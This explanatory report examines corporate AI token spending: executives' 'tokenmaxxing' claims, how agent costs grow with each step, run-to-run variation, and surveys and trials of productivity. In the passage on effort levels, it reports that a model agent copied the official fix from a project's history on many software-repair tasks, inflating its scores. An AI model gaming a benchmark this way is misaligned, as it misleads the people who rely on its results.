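Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people will not try something new without an incentive, though he thought Amazon's version did not sound "very healthy". An employee who spends a week on failed experiments has nothing to deliver, but may have learned which jobs to give an agent and can pass that on. At Shopify, a sales representative without technical training used Cursor to build a tool that compares the speed of a prospective customer's website with Shopify's. Thawar told First Round that Cursor use was growing fastest in customer support and sales, which delighted him. At Accenture, Kwak presented heavy use by non-engineers as part of a cost problem, but neither Kwak nor Thawar had shown what that use was worth.

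Some executives went further and treated high spending as a good sign. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said it would be deeply alarming if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that process those tokens, and Munis notes that Huang gave no reason for choosing half. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". If that is accurate, the tokens were well worth the money. But the engineer was already Bosworth's best, so a manager can infer little from his results about what the same budget would do for anyone else.

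Thawar argued that $1,000 a month was "too cheap" a price for a 10 per cent gain in an engineer's productivity. For an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, the gain would be worth $20,000 and the tokens would cost $12,000, so he is right if the gain is real. He was also happy for engineers to spend $10,000 a month if they were getting value, but the same engineer would then have to become 60 per cent more productive to cover the cost. Token counts don't measure either gain. Shopify found that employees who used AI tools tended to have more impact, but good engineers may be quicker to try new tools. The company planned to repeat the analysis after a few more years, but by then reviewers would have been rating colleagues on how "AI native" they were, which could produce a link between AI use and good reviews even if the tools had no effect on their work.

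Orosz compared token counts to the lines of code that managers once used to judge programmers, which rewarded anyone who wrote more than necessary. Alex Salazar, who runs the software company Arcade, thinks a high count can be a bad sign, because people may be repairing output they do not trust. Dev Interrupted's *Whether tokenmaxxing or tokenminimizing, you’re measuring the wrong thing* quotes him. It also quotes a later message in which Bosworth told Meta's staff that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind."

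Conaway's main objection is that tokens are an input, and a team can double its input without delivering more. Conaway would instead judge AI by outcomes that software teams already record, such as how quickly they deliver changes and how long they take to fix failures. DORA is best known for promoting such measures, but the objection holds whichever outcomes a firm prefers. Conaway would still count tokens by team, application or type of task, but regards scores for individuals as harmful. The article also mentions developers who kept their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead of colleagues. This weakens the argument from experimentation, since a firm gains much less from a discovery that one employee hides.

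On 27 October, Amazon similarly told its engineers that using more tokens was not the same as delivering more value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) reports that Amazon still considers token use a potentially useful signal, but warns that making it a target may add cost or complexity. Engineers will have to trust their managers not to treat the signal as a target, and many engineers did not trust them to do so in May.

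## Why the cost of a task is hard to predict

A company that stops ranking employees by how many tokens they use still has to pay for the tokens. Budgeting for them is hard because the cost of a given kind of task varies when an AI agent does it. The same task can easily cost twice as much as it did the day before, and a job that takes four times as many steps as another can cost ten times as much.

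### How the bill grows with each step

A language model keeps no memory between requests. Each request in agentic work therefore resends the full conversation history, according to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to using images with Claude. At every step, the agent's software has to send the instructions, the tool descriptions, the files the agent has opened and the results of its commands.

If the first step reads c tokens and each later step adds d more, then n steps read a total of

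nc + d × n(n − 1)/2

The c term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the d term grows roughly with the square of that number. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens (c) and adds 5,000 at each step (d) reads 425,000 tokens over ten steps and 4.7 million over forty, which is about eleven times the input for four times the steps. At the fortieth step, the agent reads 215,000 tokens to produce one more action.

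Both c and d depend on what the agent uses. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts the overhead of Claude's browser tools at about 6,600 tokens per request, before the agent opens a page. A typical web page adds about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000. Timing also matters. If the agent above opens such a paper at its fifth step, it rereads the paper at each of the remaining thirty-five steps, which adds 4.4 million tokens and nearly doubles the total. If it opens the paper at the thirty-fifth step, the extra is 625,000 tokens. The person who assigned the task could not know in advance which would happen.

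### Caching, trimming and cheaper models

Suppliers reduce the cost of rereading by caching, which is storing the processed context and reusing it at the next step. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store new context for five minutes, 25% more than the ordinary input price. The forty-step agent stores 215,000 tokens and rereads the other 4.5 million at a fortieth of the ordinary price.

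A firm can also trim the context. Suppose that after every ten steps the agent writes a 5,000-token summary, then continues with its original 20,000 tokens and the summary instead of the full history. Its total input falls from 4.7 million tokens to about 2.1 million.

The table compares these methods on three models, using Anthropic's prices and OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest models. It assumes that every model takes the same steps and writes 1,000 of the 5,000 tokens added at each step.

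| | 10 steps | 40 steps | 40 steps, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, no caching | $3.80 | $39.20 | $18.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, caching | $1.12 | $4.65 | $4.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, caching | $1.67 | $9.17 | $7.47 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, caching | $0.02 | $0.34 | $0.07 |

With caching on Fable 5.2, a forty-step task costs only about four times as much as a ten-step one. The formula still includes the square of the number of steps, but rereading is so cheap that this term adds little to the total. Trimming slightly raises the bill because the summaries cost more to write than they save. On Astra, rereading costs five times as much, and trimming saves almost a fifth of the bill.

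Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, is by far the cheapest, but its cost rises fastest as the number of steps grows. Anthropic charges five times as much for any Haiku request whose prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and the agent passes that length at its eighteenth step. Forty steps therefore cost about twenty times as much as ten. Trimming the prompts keeps them all below the limit and cuts the cost by nearly four fifths. *GPT-6 Astra* sets out a similar rule at OpenAI, which doubles its input and cache prices for prompts over 272,000 tokens. The agent in the table would reach that length at its fifty-second step.

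A cheaper model saves less than the table suggests if it takes more steps or if it fails and the work has to be redone. Caching can also fail if the agent waits more than five minutes for a test to finish, because the stored context expires and the next step has to store all of it again. At the fortieth step on Fable 5.2, that would cost $2.15 instead of about nine cents. A firm can pay $16 per million tokens to store context for an hour, but it has to guess whether the agent will need it.

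The largest part of an agent's bill depends on the supplier's prices and on how much the agent reads and writes, so findings can differ from one study to another. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that rereading stored context was the biggest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every phase of its work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found that output made up 2.7 per cent of the tokens that the Chinese model Kimi K3 processed, but 51 per cent of the cost. Smékal concludes that a firm using Kimi K3 would save more by getting the agent to finish in fewer steps than by shortening what it reads.

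### Turning a long PDF into Markdown

The same arithmetic applies to the job that Henderson joked about at Accenture, turning a PDF into images and then into Markdown. Anthropic counts one token for each patch of an image 28 pixels square, rounding up at the edges. A US letter page at 100 dots per inch is 850 by 1,100 pixels, or 31 × 40 patches, which makes 1,240 tokens. At twice the resolution, the page would take 4,819 tokens, unless it exceeded the model's size limit and Anthropic's system shrank it. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* uses patches 32 pixels square and, in its worked example, multiplies the number of patches by 1.2. By that rule, the page at 100 dots per inch takes 1,134 tokens.

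The fifty-page report described earlier would need about 33,000 output tokens as Markdown. Its page images add 62,000 input tokens. The cost on Fable 5.2 depends on how the software handles the job:

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| All the page images in one request | $1.83 |
| The PDF itself in one request | $2.10 |
| An agent working page by page, with caching | $3.11 |
| An agent working page by page, without caching | $27.95 |

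Uploading the PDF costs more than sending the images alone because the model reads both an image of each page and the text extracted from it, as Anthropic's *PDF support* explains. The agent in the table starts with 20,000 tokens and, each time it converts a new page, rereads every earlier page and the Markdown it has already written. The same instruction could therefore cost fifteen times as much in one tool as in another. Accenture has not said which method its staff used.

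These pages also contain fairly little text. Anthropic estimates that a typical page has 1,500 to 3,000 text tokens, and at 3,000 tokens a page, uploading and converting the report would cost $7.70. Converting the lighter report from images on Haiku 5.5 would cost about two cents. A firm worried about the cost of this kind of task could save most of the money by changing the default model.

Ordinary conversion software uses no tokens. Most PDFs exported from a word processor store their text as characters, which a program can copy out directly. According to a workshop by IBM Granite Community, extracting the text first with Docling, a document-conversion program, should take fewer tokens than uploading the PDF to Claude when a document is mostly text. For the fifty-page report, the extracted text would be about 33,000 input tokens, compared with 95,000 for the PDF. An employee who asked several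 separate questions about the report would save that difference each time.

A scan is a picture of a page, so it contains no characters to copy. Conventional text-recognition software can read a clean scan of plain prose, but it often fails on tables with merged cells or charts without printed values. *PDF support (Claude)*, a glossary entry from the software vendor PromptLayer, lists charts, tables, diagrams and scanned material as cases where page images are especially useful. Such documents also tend to be expensive to process. Anthropic warns that PDFs with small type, complex tables or heavy graphics can fill a model's context before they reach the page limit. It would make sense to run the conventional software first and send the model only the pages that software gets wrong. If that were five of the fifty pages, using the model would cost about 18 cents.

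### How much repeated runs differ

Bai and colleagues ran eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three versions of Claude Sonnet, on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source software with tests that check each repair. Each model attempted each problem four times, using the same agent software. On average, the most expensive of the four attempts cost about twice as much as the cheapest. At the extreme, one run used thirty times as many tokens as another on the same problem.

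These models are now several generations old, but Smékal found similar variation in a newer one. He took five of the same problems, wrote twelve descriptions of each, and had Kimi K3 attempt every description fifteen times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 2,700 runs. The cost of repeated runs varied by a typical factor of 1.34, so about two thirds of the attempts at a task that usually costs $1 would cost between 75 cents and $1.34. The most expensive of four runs would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the doubling that Bai and colleagues observed. The factor of thirty is rare, but a firm that runs thousands of tasks should expect a few differences that large.

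Smékal found that describing the task more fully lowered the average cost but did not reduce this variation. When he cut a detailed specification down to a short account of what the user wanted, the cost rose by 30 per cent overall, but by only 13 per cent on one problem and 115 per cent on another. At low effort, the cheapest description for four of the five problems was raw output from a failed test, which an engineer in a hurry might paste in without formatting it.

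The quality of the result also varies from run to run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six pairings of a coding agent with a model on a task scored by how well the finished program made predictions on unseen data. The six average scores differed by at most 0.0095 points, while two runs of the same pairing differed by 0.0147 points on average. A manager who tried each pairing once and kept the one with the highest score would have been choosing largely by luck.

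### Whether more tokens bring more success

Bai and colleagues also ranked each model's four attempts at a problem by cost. The second-cheapest attempts succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, but more expensive attempts brought no clear improvement. In the expensive attempts, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Every model also tended to use more tokens on problems that no model solved than on problems that all of them solved. For Kimi K2, the difference was about two million tokens. The agents had no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop, so some of the most expensive attempts failed.

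That comparison cannot show what would happen if a user chose to pay for more computation, because an attempt that goes wrong may cost more as a result. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested that choice directly in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. The researchers varied this setting for eight models on tests of mathematics, science, computer administration and software repair, keeping the tasks and instructions the same.

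Higher effort often solved more tasks overall, but it also raised the cost of tasks that didn't need it. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the average cost of such a software repair rose from $0.27 to $1.24 because the model made 28 calls instead of 15 and processed a longer history on each call. Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, needed about 22 calls, compared with five at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

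Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from copying. In the original software-repair test, agents could find the official fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75 per cent at the second-highest setting. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the higher setting fell from 77 to 59 per cent.

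Models sometimes failed at higher effort on tasks they had solved at lower effort. After one increase in effort, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five administration tasks it had previously failed, but failed eight it had previously solved. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, so much of this could be ordinary variation between runs. When they repeated runs on another test, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The results therefore don't establish that extra effort makes a model worse at particular tasks. But a user who pays for only one run cannot tell afterwards whether the cheaper setting would have worked.

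Sun and colleagues suggest running a task at the lowest effort setting first and retrying at the highest only if the result fails a check. On the administration tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 76 to 83 per cent and cut its cost by 9 per cent compared with always using the highest setting. Part of that gain comes from having a second attempt. The method also needs a reliable check, which software tests may provide for code, but there is no comparable test for a strategy memo.

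The token bill may be the smaller part of the cost. Sun and colleagues valued the user's waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. In one of their comparisons, waiting made up more than 80 per cent of the total cost at every setting. This assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works. If the user takes a lunch break during that time, the token bill is nearly the whole cost.

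### Estimating the cost in advance

An experienced engineer may not be able to predict which jobs will be expensive. SWE-bench Verified includes software developers' estimates of how long each repair would take a person, and Bai and colleagues found that these were only weakly related to token use. About 7 per cent of the repairs that the developers thought would take under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average repair they expected to take over an hour.

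The agents were little better at predicting their own token use. Bai and colleagues let each one inspect the software and then asked it to estimate how many tokens it would need. The correlation between estimated and actual use was never above 0.39, so even the best estimates explained only about 15 per cent of the variation. Every model also underestimated its use, especially of input tokens. Two older versions of Claude Sonnet spent more than twice as much on estimating as on doing the task.

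Running the task once gave much better predictions. Smékal used four of his problems to learn how cost changed with the description and the effort setting, then predicted the cost of the fifth. With no run of the new problem, the typical error was 161 per cent. One trial run, which cost 11 cents, cut the error to 36 per cent, and ten runs cut it only to 25 per cent. After one trial run, a firm that wanted its budget to cover 90 per cent of the combinations would still have to allow 1.9 times the predicted cost. Smékal tested only one model and five problems, so these figures may not apply to other work. The method is useful only for recurring work, such as checking each new invoice, because a trial run of a one-off job completes the job.

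### Why cheaper tokens can mean a bigger bill

The total bill is the product of three quantities:

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × average price per token

A lower price reduces the bill only if the other two factors don't rise enough to offset it. Anthropic's price for Opus models has dropped from $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1 to $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. A chat on Opus 4.1 costs 10.5 cents and an agent session on Opus 5.5 costs 40 cents, using Indiana's planning figures for the size of each. An employee who replaced every Opus 4.1 chat with an Opus 5.5 agent session would therefore cost the firm nearly four times as much, even though each token is 73 per cent cheaper.

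Firms also tend to move to newer models instead of keeping an old one as its price falls. When Bai and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's leading models, cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50, while GPT-6 Luna costs 10 cents and 50 cents, so a firm's average price per token could rise or fall depending on which model its staff choose.

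Reasoning models use substantially more tokens per task than ordinary ones, so the price of a finished answer from them has fallen less than their price per token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of model prices, found that reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much per token as ordinary ones to about half as much within two quarters, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

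Suppliers can also change how they count tokens. Anthropic states that its models from Opus 4.7 onwards split text differently and may count up to 35 per cent more tokens in the same passage. A customer who moved from an older model to one of these at the same listed price could therefore pay up to 35 per cent more for the same documents. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 5.5, the input price per token fell by 73 per cent, but the input price of a page of text may have fallen by only 64 per cent.

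Lower prices also make new uses worthwhile. A firm that would not pay a dollar to have an agent check an invoice may have it check every invoice at five cents each. If halving the price leads people to use more than twice as many tokens, spending rises. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar pattern in Britain, where more efficient steam engines had led people to burn more coal. The higher spending can be worthwhile if the extra checks catch enough errors to cover their cost.

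### One task and ten thousand tasks

A finance department usually needs to predict the total for the month, not the cost of each task. The total is much steadier because unusually expensive and cheap runs tend to offset each other. Suppose tasks cost $1 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely costs vary) of $2. Any one task could easily cost $3 or $5. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the total for N tasks is $2 × √N. For 10,000 tasks, that is $200 on a bill of about $10,000, so chance would seldom move the total by more than 4 per cent.

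The forecast holds only while the mix of work stays the same. On Fable 5.2 with caching, 10,000 tasks of ten steps each would cost about $11,200. If a tenth of them grew to forty steps because staff began giving the agent harder jobs, the bill would rise 31 per cent, to about $14,700. A change of default model or effort setting would affect every task at once, so no other tasks would offset the change in cost.

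Justice Kwak told his Accenture colleagues that AI spending was becoming "very unpredictable". In a firm with hundreds of thousands of employees, random differences in cost between individual runs should mostly average out, so the more likely causes are changes in how many tasks people start, what kind of work they give to AI and which models they use. A firm can forecast these changes only if it records what employees used the tokens for.

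## What executives and workers say in surveys

Token records show what a firm spends on AI, but not what it gains. Consultancies, central banks and universities surveyed tens of thousands of workers and executives about those gains and published the results in 2026. About four in five workers said AI made them more productive. Executives' answers about their firms varied far more. In one survey 98 per cent reported a positive return, while in another 89 per cent saw no effect on productivity.

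### The saved working day

The most quoted figure from workers is a saving of one day a week. It comes from Boston Consulting Group's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 people. Among frontline employees, meaning office workers who manage nobody, 42 per cent of those who used AI at least several times a week reported saving eight hours or more a week.

Rogelberg (2026), in *AI productivity gains are real but so is bad management*, described all of the nearly 12,000 respondents as frontline employees, but only about a third were. The others were managers and leaders. Among regular users of AI, 52 per cent of managers and 60 per cent of leaders reported saving at least a day, compared with 42 per cent of frontline employees. The 42 per cent leaves out frontline employees who seldom or never used AI. Regular users made up 74 per cent of the frontline group, so those who reported saving at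 least a day were about 31 per cent of it.

BCG's slides do not give the wording of the question, so some respondents may have considered only how quickly AI produces a first draft, while others may have subtracted the time they spent fixing it. That time could be considerable, since 52 per cent of all respondents said AI had increased the time they spent reviewing and correcting its output.

Two thirds of the frontline users said their employer gave them little or no guidance on what to do with the time they saved, and 58 per cent did not put it into more strategic work. BCG (2026) concluded in an accompanying article that saved time "leaks out of the organization" unless the company tracks and reinvests it. Some of the time may have gone into useful routine work, which BCG's question about strategic work would not measure.

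Other surveys found similar enthusiasm but did not ask about hours. In Accenture's *Pulse of Change* (2026), 81 per cent of 3,000 employees at large organisations felt AI tools had increased their overall productivity.

### How eight hours can become two

A hypothetical marketing assistant works 40 hours a week and reports that AI saves her eight of them. She is thinking of the first drafts she no longer writes herself. The figures are illustrative, not taken from any survey.

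| | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Saving she reports | 8.0 |
| Checking what the AI wrote | −2.0 |
| Redoing work that turned out to be wrong | −1.5 |
| Actual saving | 4.5 |
| Waiting for colleagues, longer breaks and gaps too short to use | −2.5 |
| Time she spends on extra work | 2.0 |

If she really saved eight hours and spent them on more of the same work, her output would rise by 25 per cent, because she would finish the old week's work in 32 hours. With the deductions, she finishes it in 35.5 hours and does two more hours of work, which raises her output by about 6 per cent. If 31 per cent of the firm's employees gained as much as she does and the rest gained nothing, the firm's output would rise by less than 2 per cent.

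Even then, a marketing department that produces more brochures might not increase sales, just as faster letters led to few extra closed claims for the insurer in the earlier example.

The deductions could be smaller than these, or she may have already made some of them before she answered. Better drafts could also be worth something to the firm even if they save no time. But her starting figure may be wrong, since controlled experiments have found that workers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. The unused hours also have some value, at least to her, though a finance chief wouldn't see it in sales or profit. Two thirds of BCG's regular users said they enjoyed work more since adopting AI.

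### What executives count as value

Accenture also surveyed 3,000 top executives between April and June 2026, at organisations with revenue above $500 million in 20 countries. It asked to what extent their organisation had "realized measurable business value from AI implementation so far". Only 23 per cent reported widespread, sustained value, down from 32 per cent earlier in the year. According to CIO Dive (2026), most companies saw some positive impact, but "sustained" value meant an impact that they could report to their board.

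Muqsit Ashraf of Accenture told CIO Dive that companies had rolled out tools widely, and that the tools sped up individual tasks but had no effect on company-wide profit. This explains the low figure better than it explains the fall, because a company with sustained value in the winter should still have had it in the summer. Executives may have become stricter about what they would defend to a board, or Accenture may have surveyed a different mix of companies.

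KPMG, another consultancy, found a change in the opposite direction. In its *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), 76 per cent of 2,145 senior leaders said AI was delivering meaningful business value, up 12 percentage points from the previous quarter. Both results could be right if more companies were getting some value while fewer were willing to call it widespread and sustained.

KPMG's own figures vary greatly with the wording. *Growing adoption signals progress as cost visibility and accountability drive AI value* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of organisations "realize meaningful business value" where the chief executive is accountable for decisions based on AI, compared with 21 per cent where the chief executive is not. If these two groups make up the whole sample, the overall figure cannot be 76 per cent, so KPMG must have counted meaningful value in two different ways. Only 14 and 4 per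 cent respectively reported an established return on investment.

The most favourable result is in EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026), based on an online survey of 534 senior US leaders in April and May. Of those whose organisations were investing in AI, 98 per cent said they had seen a positive return on that investment. EY also reported returns in areas such as cybersecurity and customer satisfaction, so respondents were apparently not limited to financial gains. A leader could also truthfully report a positive return on one successful project while the company lost money on the rest.

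In McKinsey's survey for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 80 per cent of respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it. The second figure had hardly changed in a year, although the share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents had risen from 27 to 40 per cent. About 6 per cent of respondents said AI had a significant impact and accounted for at least 5 per cent of profit.

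Accenture's *Widespread AI Adoption in the UK Has Yet to Scale* (2026) surveyed 510 business leaders in the UK and Ireland and came closer to asking what would happen without AI. More than a quarter said that switching AI off would have little immediate impact on how their organisation operated, and nearly half said AI had so far had little impact on profit and loss. They may also have been unaware of some of its benefits and costs, because 24 per cent of workers in a companion survey had found their own AI tools.

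### What economists found when they asked about sales

Economists have generally asked about a specific quantity instead of "value". Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how much using AI had changed the firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. Respondents could choose no impact, a rise of less than or more than 5 per cent, or a fall of less than or more than 5 per cent.

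Eighty-nine per cent of respondents reported no impact. Yotzov and colleagues estimated an average gain of 0.29 per cent over the three years, counting each small effect as 2.5 per cent and each large one as 7.5 per cent. More than 90 per cent of respondents also reported no effect on the number of employees.

The sample is a strength of this work. Central banks run three of the four surveys, and in the American and British ones, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm their identities and do not pay them. Paid online surveys of senior executives can attract impostors, as many as 80 per cent in one study that Yotzov and colleagues cite.

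Still, AI did not necessarily fail in the 89 per cent of firms that reported no impact. About 31 per cent of all the firms surveyed used no AI, and they seem to be included in the 89 per cent. If every firm that reported an effect was using AI, about 16 per cent of the firms using AI saw one. The three years also began well before companies used agents widely. And executives may answer "no impact" because they cannot see a small one. If a firm's sales per employee rise by 4 per cent one year and fall by 1 per cent the next for reasons unrelated to AI, nobody could pick out a half-point gain from AI in the accounts.

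Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 US employees. They were somewhat more positive than executives about the past three years, but they expected AI to raise sales per worker by only 0.9 per cent over the next three, while US executives expected 2.3 per cent. Workers are therefore not always more positive than executives. Much of the contrast between workers' reports of a saved day and executives' reports of no matching profit comes from asking workers about their own time and executives about the firm.

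The employees used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, including those who did not use it. BCG's respondents who saved a whole day must therefore have used it much more than average, or saved several hours for every hour they used it.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found a similar gap in the answers of individual executives. They surveyed 748 people, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives estimated how much AI had changed output per worker in 2025 and, separately, how much it had changed revenue and employment. The last two answers imply a productivity figure of their own:

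implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

On average, the executives reported that AI raised productivity by 1.8 per cent, but their answers on revenue and employment implied a gain of 0.6 per cent. For example, if an executive says that AI raised productivity by 3 per cent, but also that it raised revenue by 1 per cent and left staff numbers unchanged, the implied productivity gain is 1 per cent. The median executive reported no gain, so the average gain came from a minority of firms.

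Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects better quality and faster work that has yet to bring in revenue. They note that the executives' forecasts for 2026 also imply a gain of 1.8 per cent, which would fit revenue arriving a year late. That is possible, but the 2026 figure is only a forecast, and executives who were too optimistic about AI in general would produce the same pattern.

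Such forecasts have sometimes been too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the coming year. About half that share reported a reduction at the end of the year. EY found that 35 per cent of leaders had expected to be spending at least $10 million on AI by now, but only 23 per cent were.

The economists' surveys also found little effect on jobs so far. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over three years, and Baslandze and colleagues estimated a fall of less than 0.4 per cent in 2026. Duke Fuqua's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026) reported that the same trends continued in a follow-up survey of finance chiefs in early 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists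 Carollo, Crane and colleagues also judged the effects on productivity and employment across the US economy to be small. They think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before companies adopted generative AI.

Even the estimated share of firms using AI depends on the survey. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it at 17 to 20 per cent of US businesses between December and May, and TechInformed reports just over 21 per cent for the second quarter. Yotzov and colleagues found 78 per cent in the United States. Their figure is higher partly because it gives more weight to firms with more employees, which are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, shows that weighting by employment raises the bureau's estimate from 18 to 32 per cent. Other differences, such as the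 questions asked and the firms sampled, must account for the rest of the gap.

The executive surveys look less contradictory when the table shows what each one counted.

| Survey | Respondents | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 534 US leaders, April–May 2026 | A positive return from AI initiatives, among firms investing in AI | 98% |
| KPMG | 2,145 leaders in 20 countries, second quarter of 2026 | Meaningful business value | 76% |
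| Tinkoff and colleagues | McKinsey's global survey, published August 2026 | Any effect on operating profit | 37% |
| Accenture | 3,000 executives in 20 countries, April–June 2026 | Widespread, sustained business value | 23% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, November 2025–January 2026 | Any effect on sales per employee, good or bad | 11% |

### Who answers and who asks

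Many of these executives approved the spending they were judging. An executive who has told the board that AI will pay off has a reason to call the return positive, especially when the question doesn't define "return". This may help explain why leaders in BCG's survey reported larger savings than frontline staff, though leaders may also do more of the reading and writing that AI speeds up. Mark Ma's Fortune article *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that management's optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity.

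The consultancies also have a commercial interest in their findings. Accenture published its 23 per cent figure on 26 July, three days before launching its token-management service, and recommended that companies redesign work and roles, which it helps clients do. BCG likewise advises companies to redesign whole processes instead of buying more tools. It supports this advice by reporting that 53 per cent of respondents saved a day a week at companies that had redesigned work or built new products with AI, compared with 31 per cent at companies that had only handed out tools. But companies already doing well with AI would have had more reason to go beyond handing out tools, so the comparison does not show that redesign caused the savings.

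Baslandze and colleagues, who work at two Federal Reserve banks and Duke University and have no consulting service to sell, also found a gap between personal and company-wide gains. The finance chiefs they surveyed gave answers that differed by a factor of three. The consultancies' financial interest is a better reason to doubt their explanations of the gap than to doubt that it exists.

### Whether firms know how to measure

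Surveys are more reliable when they ask executives about their own budgets and records. In a May 2026 survey of more than 1,400 IT leaders, the biggest barrier to evaluating AI suppliers' prices was difficulty budgeting for charges based on tokens and model use. IDC's *Tokenmaxxing Is Dead. The Governance Gap Isn’t* (2026) also describes how engineers often notice unusual costs immediately but have no authority over the budget, while the finance departments that control it may learn of the problem from an invoice weeks later.

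Organisations that struggle to budget for AI do not always overspend by much. In another IDC survey, covering the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa, 61 per cent of organisations exceeded their 2025 budget for cloud AI, but 83 per cent of those went over by less than 15 per cent. Only about one organisation in ten overspent by 15 per cent or more.

EY found that 82 per cent of leaders at organisations investing in AI said their organisation was concerned about token costs, but only 64 per cent said it both monitored token use and had clear budget limits. Since 98 per cent reported a positive return, at least 34 per cent did so without both controls. Some may have known their costs anyway, for example because they paid per user. Others were probably reporting an impression, because nobody can calculate a return without knowing the cost.

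KPMG reports that 15 per cent of leaders with strong visibility of their AI costs had achieved a return on investment, compared with 3 per cent of those without it. Companies that track their costs may be better able to cut waste and so improve their return. They may also be able to prove a return that other companies have but cannot document. Even so, most leaders with strong visibility of their costs did not report a return.

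Tom's Hardware inferred from the Accenture recording that no one is sure how to measure AI's effectiveness, but 699 of the 748 executives in Baslandze and colleagues' survey gave a usable estimate of AI's effect on productivity in 2025. At most 7 per cent skipped the question or said they were not sure. The executives were willing to give a number whether or not they had measured anything, however, and their answers on revenue implied a much smaller effect on productivity.

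These results support a narrower claim than the headline: many companies have incomplete cost records, and many executives lack a consistent estimate of the benefit. They do not show that measurement is impossible, or that AI fails to help, since a firm with poor records could miss a real gain as easily as imagine one. A better survey would ask executives how they reached their answers, and in particular whether they had compared similar work done with and without AI.

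## What controlled experiments found

Accenture had taken part in a controlled experiment nearly three years before Justice Kwak spoke to his colleagues. In July 2023 it offered a coding assistant to a randomly chosen group of developers in Southeast Asia and withheld it from the others for five months. Researchers and other companies have run similar trials with programmers, office workers and customer service staff.

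### What random assignment does

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example randomly picks 25 of its 50 claims handlers and gives them the letter-writing tool. Because the two groups differ only by chance, the other 25 show roughly what would have happened without the tool. If the handlers without the tool close 80 claims each in a month and those with it close 83, the estimated effect is three more claims per handler per month.

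People who receive a tool do not always use it. If only 15 of the 25 open it, the gain of three claims is an average across users and non-users. Economists call this average the intention-to-treat effect, and it is what the insurer gets from offering the tool. Comparing the 15 users with the ten who ignored it would be a mistake, because handlers who try new software may be quicker or less busy than those who don't. The usual method keeps the two halves intact and divides by the difference in use:

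effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ (share of the first half using the tool − share of the second half using it)

Nobody in the second half has the tool, so the result is 3 ÷ 0.6, or five claims per user. This figure is right only if the tool made no difference to the ten handlers who never opened it, and it does not show what those ten would have gained by using the tool. The division also magnifies any chance error in the original figure, so a trial with low take-up produces a less precise estimate.

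### Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the Accenture trial together with two others. All three tested the 2022 and 2023 versions of GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed but could not work through a task as an agent. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, the companies designed and ran the trials. Two of the six researchers worked for Microsoft, GitHub's parent company.

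Microsoft offered Copilot to about half of 1,746 developers. Accenture offered it to 61 per cent of 320 developers, trained that group and asked their managers to encourage its use. The third company, an unnamed electronics manufacturer, invited all 3,054 of its developers but randomised the dates, so some teams had the tool six weeks before others.

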